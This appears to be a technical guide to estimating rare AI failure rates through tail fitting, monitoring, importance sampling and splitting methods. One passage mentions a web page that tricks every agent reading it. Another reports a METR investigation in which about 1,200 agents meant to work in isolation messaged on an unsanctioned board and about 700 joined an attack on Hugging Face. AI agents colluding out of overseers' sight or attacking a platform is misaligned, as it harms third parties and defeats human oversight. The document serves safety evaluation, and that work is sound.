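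In the second approach, an evaluator could set ln σ = a + bt, where t is the number of weeks since release. In the chat-model example, if σ grew by 2% a week, it would rise from 1 to 1.22 in ten weeks. The failure rate would then rise from one in 300,000 to one in 70,000, even if the share of scores above 4 stayed at 1%. If the same trend continued for a year, the failure rate would reach one in 1,700. However, no theorem justifies that extrapolation, and the trend could stop at any time.

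The tail index γ is harder to track. With 5,000 scored inputs a week and a threshold that 5% of them exceed, there are 250 excesses a week. By Zhou's formula, detecting a change of 0.1 in a γ near zero takes about 1,570 excesses before the change and as many after it, or more than six weeks of data on each side. It is therefore usually better to hold γ constant between releases and let the threshold and scale vary.

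After a release, the evaluator should refit the tail to scores from the new version. Rerunning the old evaluation set gives a quick first comparison. If 100 of 2,000 inputs exceeded the threshold under the old version and 140 do under the new one, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, even if we treat the two sets of scores as independent. *RADE* recommends also testing each update on a fresh set of inputs from a shifted distribution, because a fixed set can't contain new kinds of request.

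The judge can also change over time, because a provider can replace the model without notice. For this reason, *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, records which judge model produced each batch of scores. An evaluator can check for a change in the judge by keeping a few hundred old outputs, scoring them again every week, and seeing whether their scores move.

### Failures with a shared cause

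Forecasts also go wrong when runs are not independent. Suppose each of 1,200 agent runs has a failure rate of one in 10,000. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^1,200, or about 11%. The chance of five or more is about one in 5 million, and the chance of 100 or more is below one in 10^250.

Now suppose that half of the failure rate comes from a shared cause, such as a web page that tricks every agent that reads it. The page is present in one out of every 10,000 batches, and half the runs in that batch fail. Averaged over all batches, the failure rate per run is still one in 10,000.

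| | Independent runs | Half the failure rate from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in 1,200 runs | 11% | 6% |
| Hundreds of failures in 1,200 runs | Effectively zero | 1 in 10,000 |

The chance of any failure falls by half, but a mass failure goes from practically impossible to something a developer who runs many batches should expect to see.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

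Adding runs to a batch provides little evidence about a cause that affects the whole batch. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one batch in 1,000 has a failure from such a cause, the evaluator needs about 3,000 independent batches without one, however many runs each contains. If that is too many to run, it may be better to remove the connections between runs, for example by giving agents separate memory and blocking messages between them.

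### Clusters and the extremal index

Weaker dependence produces clusters, such as several high scores in a row from one conversation. The extremal index, θ, measures this. If a long sequence has an average of τ scores above a very high level, the chance of having none approaches

exp(−θτ),

as *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) sets out. For independent scores, θ is 1. Smaller values mean more clustering, and the average cluster usually contains about 1/θ high scores, although *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (2018) concerns cases where that relation fails.

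If one reply in a million exceeds a given level, a million replies will contain one such reply on average, so τ = 1. With θ = 1, the chance that at least one reply exceeds the level is 63%. With θ = 0.2, the chance is only 18%, but when at least one reply exceeds the level, about five do on average. An evaluator who ignores clustering would overstate the chance of at least one failure and understate how many failures occur together.

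To estimate θ, the evaluator groups the exceedances into clusters, a step that statisticians call declustering, and divides the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. Suppose that in a stream of 500 replies, numbers 12, 13, 15, 80, 81 and 300 exceed the threshold. The runs method starts a new cluster after a chosen number of replies below the threshold:

| Replies below the threshold that end a cluster | Clusters | Estimate of θ |
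|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.33 |

The blocks method instead divides the stream into equal blocks and treats all exceedances in a block as one cluster. With blocks of 100, it also gives 0.33 here.

Ferro and Segers proposed an estimator in 2003 that avoids choosing a run length. It uses the gaps T between successive exceedances, and *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives it in code form as

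θ̂ = 2·[Σ(T − 1)]² / [N·Σ(T − 1)(T − 2)],

where N is the number of gaps. The gaps here are 1, 2, 65, 1 and 219, so the estimate is 0.62. Six exceedances are far too few for a reliable answer by any method. *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation* (2020) proposes a test for choosing the threshold that works satisfactorily with 80 or more.

These methods infer clusters from timing alone. An AI developer often has better information, such as which replies came from the same conversation, user or prompt template, and can use it to define the clusters directly.

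Clustering also affects the tail fit. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) explain that for a stationary series, fitting a generalized Pareto tail as if the excesses were independent should still give consistent estimates. But the usual standard errors will tend to be too small. If 500 excesses come in clusters of five nearly identical scores, they contain about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error of a γ near zero is about 0.1 instead of 0.045. Resampling whole clusters when calculating the confidence interval accounts for this. The evaluator could instead keep only the highest score in each cluster, but the fit would then describe the worst score per cluster, which isn't directly a failure rate per use.

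### Monitoring a forecast and setting its expiry

Once the system is in use, the developer can count how many scores exceed each of several forecast levels, including levels well below failure. Suppose the developer scores a random sample of 100,000 of the chat model's replies each week, and the forecast failure rate is one in 300,000. The table gives thresholds that would trigger an alarm in at most about 1% of weeks if the forecast were correct.

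| Score above | Forecast count per week | Raise an alarm at | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 100 | 125 | Nearly 100% |
| 8.6 | 10 | 19 | 62% |
| 12 (failure) | 0.3 | 3 | 3% |

Counting failures alone would almost never detect a doubling within the week. The lower levels reveal it quickly if the whole tail has moved, but a new kind of failure may appear only among the highest scores. The developer should therefore watch all three levels, and read any reply that scores above 12 even if the count is below the alarm threshold.

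These alarm thresholds assume independent scores. If exceedances of 8.6 always came in clusters of five, a correct forecast would still trigger the second alarm in about 14% of weeks. Counting clusters instead of scores avoids this. The developer should also compare each week with a longer period, since a slow rise might never trigger a weekly alarm. *MOSS* compares each run's alert rate and average scores with baselines over two windows.

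A forecast should list the conditions under which it holds: the versions of the model and judge, the system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings, the source and dates of the evaluation inputs, and the number of uses it covers. It expires when any listed component changes, an alarm goes off, or the system passes that number of uses. A business that can't pin the model version should rerun a fixed test set often, since Kirgis and colleagues saw behavior reverse within two months while the model name stayed the same.

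The forecast also needs an expiry date, because attackers can adapt without any visible change in the system. To help set the date, the developer can fit the tail to one month of old scores, count exceedances in each later month, and note when the counts first depart from the forecast. If forecasts usually hold for three months and then fail, a two-month limit is reasonable. If a new attack becomes known, the developer should immediately stop using the forecast until they have tested the system against that attack.

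## Checking extrapolations against direct and importance sampling

Monitoring can show that a forecast was wrong only after people have started using the system. Before release, an evaluator can test the forecasting method on inputs that already have scores, or compare the forecast with an estimate that needs no extrapolation.

### Hiding most of the scored inputs

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 scored inputs. They can divide them at random into 100 sets of 1,000 and use each set in turn:

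1. Fit the tail to one set of 1,000 and hide the other 99,000.
2. Forecast something about the hidden inputs, such as the share that score above a given level, and give an interval.
3. Compare the forecast with the hidden scores.
4. Move on to the next set.

The evaluator should report the average error on a log scale (the bias), the share of intervals that contained the true value (the coverage), and how often and how badly the forecasts were too low. A single average can't replace these figures. Suppose one method's estimates are off by a factor of 1.6 in 90 of the 100 trials and 1,000 times too low in the other ten, while a second method's are always three times too high. Both have an average absolute error of about 0.48 orders of magnitude, but only the first would sometimes lead a developer to release a very unsafe model.

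The interval also has to match the quantity being tested. A correct interval for the score that one input in 99,000 exceeds will still miss the highest of 99,000 hidden scores too often, because that highest score depends partly on which inputs are sampled.

A hundred trials provide less evidence than they seem to, because nearly all of them test the far tail against the same few inputs. The ten highest of the 100,000 scores are hidden in nearly every trial. If those ten inputs happen to be unusually risky, nearly all the forecasts will look too low. Only a fresh set of scored inputs can show whether the method itself forecasts too low.

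The evaluator should also keep all the wordings of one request on the same side of the split, so that the trial tests forecasts for new requests as well as new wordings.

A set of 100,000 inputs can't directly test a forecast of the one-in-a-million level. The evaluator can test two smaller extrapolations with the same hundredfold ratio, from 100 inputs to 10,000 and from 1,000 to 100,000. If the errors are similar, extrapolating from 10,000 to a million has some evidence of working about as well. If the errors grow from the first test to the second, the forecast for a million will probably be worse still.

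An evaluator can check forecasts for repeated attempts at the same input in a similar way. For example, if fitting the beta model in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to ten attempts per query gives α = 0.3 and β = 1, the forecast is that about 11% of queries will withstand 1,000 attempts. The evaluator could test this by making 1,000 attempts on each query in a random sample.

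### When counting beats extrapolation

Ahn and colleagues found that counting can beat a generalized Pareto fit at rates as low as one in a million. That result depends on the accuracy they required and how they fitted the tail, so it is a weaker objection to extrapolation than it looks.

They wanted an estimate within 10% of the true probability, 95% of the time. They simulated scores from an exact generalized Pareto distribution with γ = 0.5, estimated γ using a version of the Hill estimator with an automatically chosen cut-off, and calculated σ from that estimate and a robust average of the scores.

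At a probability of one in a million, with γ = 0.5, a 1% error in γ changes the estimate by about 12%, which is already more than they allowed. The Hill estimator also converges slowly here, because a generalized Pareto tail is a pure power law only in the limit. In their bound, the error in γ shrinks like n^(−γ/(1 + 2γ)), which is n^(−1/4) when γ = 0.5. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many samples, whereas most estimators need four times as many.

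Apart from a constant, the resulting bound on the number of samples is

(ln(1/p)/0.1)^((1 + 2γ)/γ).

For p = one in a million and γ = 0.5, this is 138⁴, or about 360 million, which is close to the roughly 400 million that counting needs.

Maximum likelihood does much better on the same kind of tail. The errors in the table come from its standard large-sample formula, applied to a generalized Pareto fit to the top 5% of scores. The calculation assumes that the tail above that threshold follows a generalized Pareto curve exactly, with γ = 0.5. The target is again a rate of one in a million.

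| Accuracy wanted, 95% of the time | Tests needed for counting | Tests needed for the tail fit |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 384 million | 4.7 million |
| Within a factor of 2 | 8 million | 100,000 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 3 million | 9,000 |

These savings disappear if the curve is wrong. Ahn and colleagues also tried a distribution with density proportional to (ln(1 + x)/(1 + x))³. With more than a billion samples, their estimate of a probability of about one in a million was still more than 10% off at every threshold they tried. The tail has γ = 0.5 in the limit, but its slope corresponds to γ = 0.68 at the one-in-100 level and still to γ = 0.58 at the one-in-a-million level. A power law in 1 + x that matches the tail at the one-in-100 level gives 2.5 in a million where the true probability is one in a million. That error is too large for 10% accuracy but would be acceptable to an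 evaluator who only needs the right order of magnitude.

Ahn and colleagues also warn that 95% confidence can leave a 5% chance that an estimate is badly wrong. If the failure would be catastrophic, that 5% matters far more than an estimated rate of one in a million. Their bound for counting requires only about four times as many samples for 99.9999% confidence as for 95%, but the extra confidence covers only sampling error.

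### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator samples outputs from a second model, called the proposal, that fails much more often than the model under test. Each output y gets a weight,

w(y) = P(y)/Q(y),

where P(y) is its probability under the model being tested and Q(y) is its probability under the proposal. With k outputs, the estimated elicitation probability is

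p̂ = (1/k)·Σ w(yᵢ)·h(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model can fail on one input in two ways. It gives instructions directly with probability 2 in 100,000 or hides them in a story with probability 8 in 100,000, so the elicitation probability is one in 10,000. A proposal distribution produces direct instructions 4% of the time and story versions 16% of the time. Both kinds of failure are 2,000 times as common as before, so each has a weight of 0.0005. In 500 samples, the evaluator expects 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, equal to the true probability. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million outputs for the same precision.

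Now suppose 20% of the proposal's outputs contain direct instructions, but only 1 in 10,000 contains instructions hidden in a story. The weights are then 0.0001 for direct instructions and 0.8 for stories.

| Stories among the 500 samples | Chance | Estimated elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2 in 100,000 (five times too low) |
| One | 5% | 162 in 100,000 (16 times too high) |

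The average over many repeats would still be correct, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. When no story appears, the 100 observed failures all have the same weight, so the calculated standard error is again only about 9% and nothing in the sample suggests a problem. If the proposal never produced stories, the estimate would be one-fifth of the true value even with unlimited samples.

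Long outputs also make the weights more variable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently by about 0.1, the weight of a 200-token output typically varies by a factor of four in either direction. A few outputs with large weights can then determine most of the estimate.

### Estimates for a fixed input

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* builds its proposal distribution by changing the target model's internal activations so that the model refuses less often. A stronger change produces more failures but also makes the importance weights more uneven. The paper therefore blends the altered model's predictions with the original's and uses only the original model after the first few tokens. It tries different settings on 10% of the requests, then uses the best one for all of them.

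On the 313 harmful requests described earlier, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. The paper reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. Importance sampling also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 prompts for each. It reduced the number of samples more for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

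The paper could not check much smaller probabilities. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 direct samples, and the comparison leaves out requests that produced no failures in the samples. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct sampling.

The paper then uses the estimates to predict the worst elicitation probability among unseen queries. It cites extreme-value theory but puts the observed distribution of elicitation probabilities directly into the formula for the maximum of n draws, without fitting a tail. The predicted worst case therefore cannot exceed the highest value in the evaluation set. Forecasting for a much larger deployment would still require fitting a tail to these estimates.

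*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reaches rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. Training uses a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely, so it can start without any examples of the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and becomes stronger if the importance weights grow too uneven.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with independently verifiable probabilities as low as one in a billion. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. One family of tests checked whether particular tokens appeared in the output. For events in this family with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, estimates from 128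 samples for events rarer than one in 10 million were correct to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeats. They report this 95% figure because an average over a limited number of runs can miss the rare, very large errors that importance sampling produces.

These events are much simpler than the failures that motivate the work, such as an agent deleting important data through a combination of tool calls. For a failure like that, it may be hard to find a smooth score to guide the training.

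Yang and colleagues also tried a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with a complete output and repeatedly changes part of it, favouring changes that raise a score. The method produced no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Small changes seldom lead from an ordinary output to an isolated group of failures.

### Splitting promising outputs

Another way to avoid a bad proposal is to sample only from the original model but spend more effort on outputs that look likely to fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics that does this.

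Suppose the model has begun 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look suspicious. The method copies answers from the suspicious group until it has 500, and cuts the other 990 down to 500. Each group keeps its total weight, so a suspicious answer now has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002 and an ordinary one has 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The model then continues all 1,000 answers. If five of the suspicious answers fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. In practice, the method repeats the regrouping several times before the answers are complete.

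The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator chooses the groups, but a poor choice makes it very noisy. In the example, a single failure among the ordinary answers would add 0.00198, about 20 times the estimate from the other group.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on toxic endings to children's stories, using a model with 33 million parameters. The best grouping they tabulate, which used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than direct sampling.

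They also report that the best versions' average estimate was closer to the true probability than the averages from two proposal-based methods, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. The reference probability, 1.24 in 100,000, is based on about 13 toxic stories among a million, so its error is about 28%. For every method, estimates from single runs varied by more than the probability itself.

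A further test shows more clearly what a proposal can miss. Liu and colleagues first estimated how often toxicity scores were at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate how often they were at least 3. Lowering the threshold raised the true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The two proposal-based methods, one of them the importance sampler from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the probability at the lower threshold at only 11 to 12 in 100,000 because their proposals concentrated on the most toxic stories. Every listed version of the weighted ensemble came within 15% of the true value. An evaluator who broadens the definition of a failure should therefore build a new proposal and draw new samples.

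### Rare inputs instead of rare outputs

All these methods estimate the elicitation probability of one fixed input. They can improve the scores used in a tail fit, but they can't show whether the tail across inputs has the right shape. To check the shape, the evaluator has to sample unusual inputs.

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare token when the inputs were drawn at random. To find the true probabilities, they ran about four billion inputs of each kind through each model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* retested their methods on probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, using small models with one to four layers.

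Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the target token, so it gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's other method divides each of the model's internal activations into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, which turns n activations into n² artificial ones. This avoids zeros, but it treats the two parts as independent. Its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

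The paper proposes multilevel splitting as an alternative. The method starts with a population of activations and a score for how close each one comes to producing the target token. At each level, it discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly without letting their scores fall below the current level. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each level. If half survive each time, 30 levels are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

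These estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. The method draws its activations from a fitted distribution, and some estimates were far too low because that distribution had the wrong tail. At a probability of one in a billion, the reference values are also uncertain, since four billion inputs contain only about four occurrences.

Which method looked better depended on how the evaluation penalized underestimates. With a true probability q and an estimate p, Wu and Hilton's loss is

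ln(p/q) + q/p − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The method that overestimates did best under this loss, but splitting did best under squared error in the log probability, which treats both directions equally. Evaluators should decide how much worse an underestimate is before they compare methods.

When the evaluator knows which inputs are dangerous, importance sampling over inputs can be simple. In the earlier example, 1% of uses allow the model to run commands and fail once in 1,000, while the others almost never fail. If half of 10,000 tests allow commands, the evaluator expects five failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which gives an estimated failure rate of 5 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 100,000. If an extrapolation from ordinary traffic differs greatly from this estimate, the evaluator has a reason to distrust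 the extrapolation.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it assumes | Rates checked | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Enough tests to see failures | Tests resemble deployment | Any rate the budget can reach | Sees no failures and gives only an upper bound |
| Tail extrapolation | A continuous score for each test input | The tail keeps its fitted shape | Worst of up to 90,000 inputs in the main misuse tests | Misses bends in the tail and kinds of input absent from the test |
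| Importance sampling over outputs | Output probabilities under both models | The proposal often produces every important kind of failure | About 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers, 1 in a billion for simple events | Misses a kind of failure, or gives a few outputs huge weights |
| Weighted ensemble | Control over partial outputs and a sign of which look risky | The sign predicts failure (for efficiency only) | About 1 in 100,000 | Most runs are too low and a few far too high |
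| Multilevel splitting of activations | Access to the model's internals | The fitted distribution of activations is right | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, on very small models | A wrong fitted tail gives the wrong rate |

Agreement between two methods is most informative when they would fail for different reasons. If an extrapolation and an importance sampler use the same judge, the judge's errors affect both estimates. Neither method will reveal a kind of input the evaluator never considered.

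### What to report

Readers can't judge an estimated failure rate without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. The table shows what a report should state. Its example is the chat model from the first section, with made-up details where that section gave none.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 conversations drawn at random from June traffic |
| Score and failure | Harmfulness rating by a named version of a classifier; above 12 is a failure |
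| Conditions | All languages and lengths pooled; model version, system prompt, filters and temperature listed |
| Threshold | 4, exceeded by 100 conversations; results for other thresholds in an appendix |
| Extrapolation distance | From a highest observed score of 8.7 to 12, and from 10,000 conversations to a million |
| Estimate and interval | One in 300,000; 90% interval from one in 4,600 to one in 19 million |
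| Checks | Bias, coverage and underestimates in held-out trials; a separate test of conversations in Welsh |
| Expiry | After a million conversations or two months, or when any listed component changes |

The interval in this example allows for sampling error in both σ and γ. Its upper end is only slightly below the limit of one in 3,300 that the 3/n rule gives without extrapolation. If the evaluator assumed γ was zero, the interval would shrink to between one in 80,000 and one in 1.1 million. The report would then have to state that assumption and give the evidence for it, because the narrower interval depends on it almost entirely.
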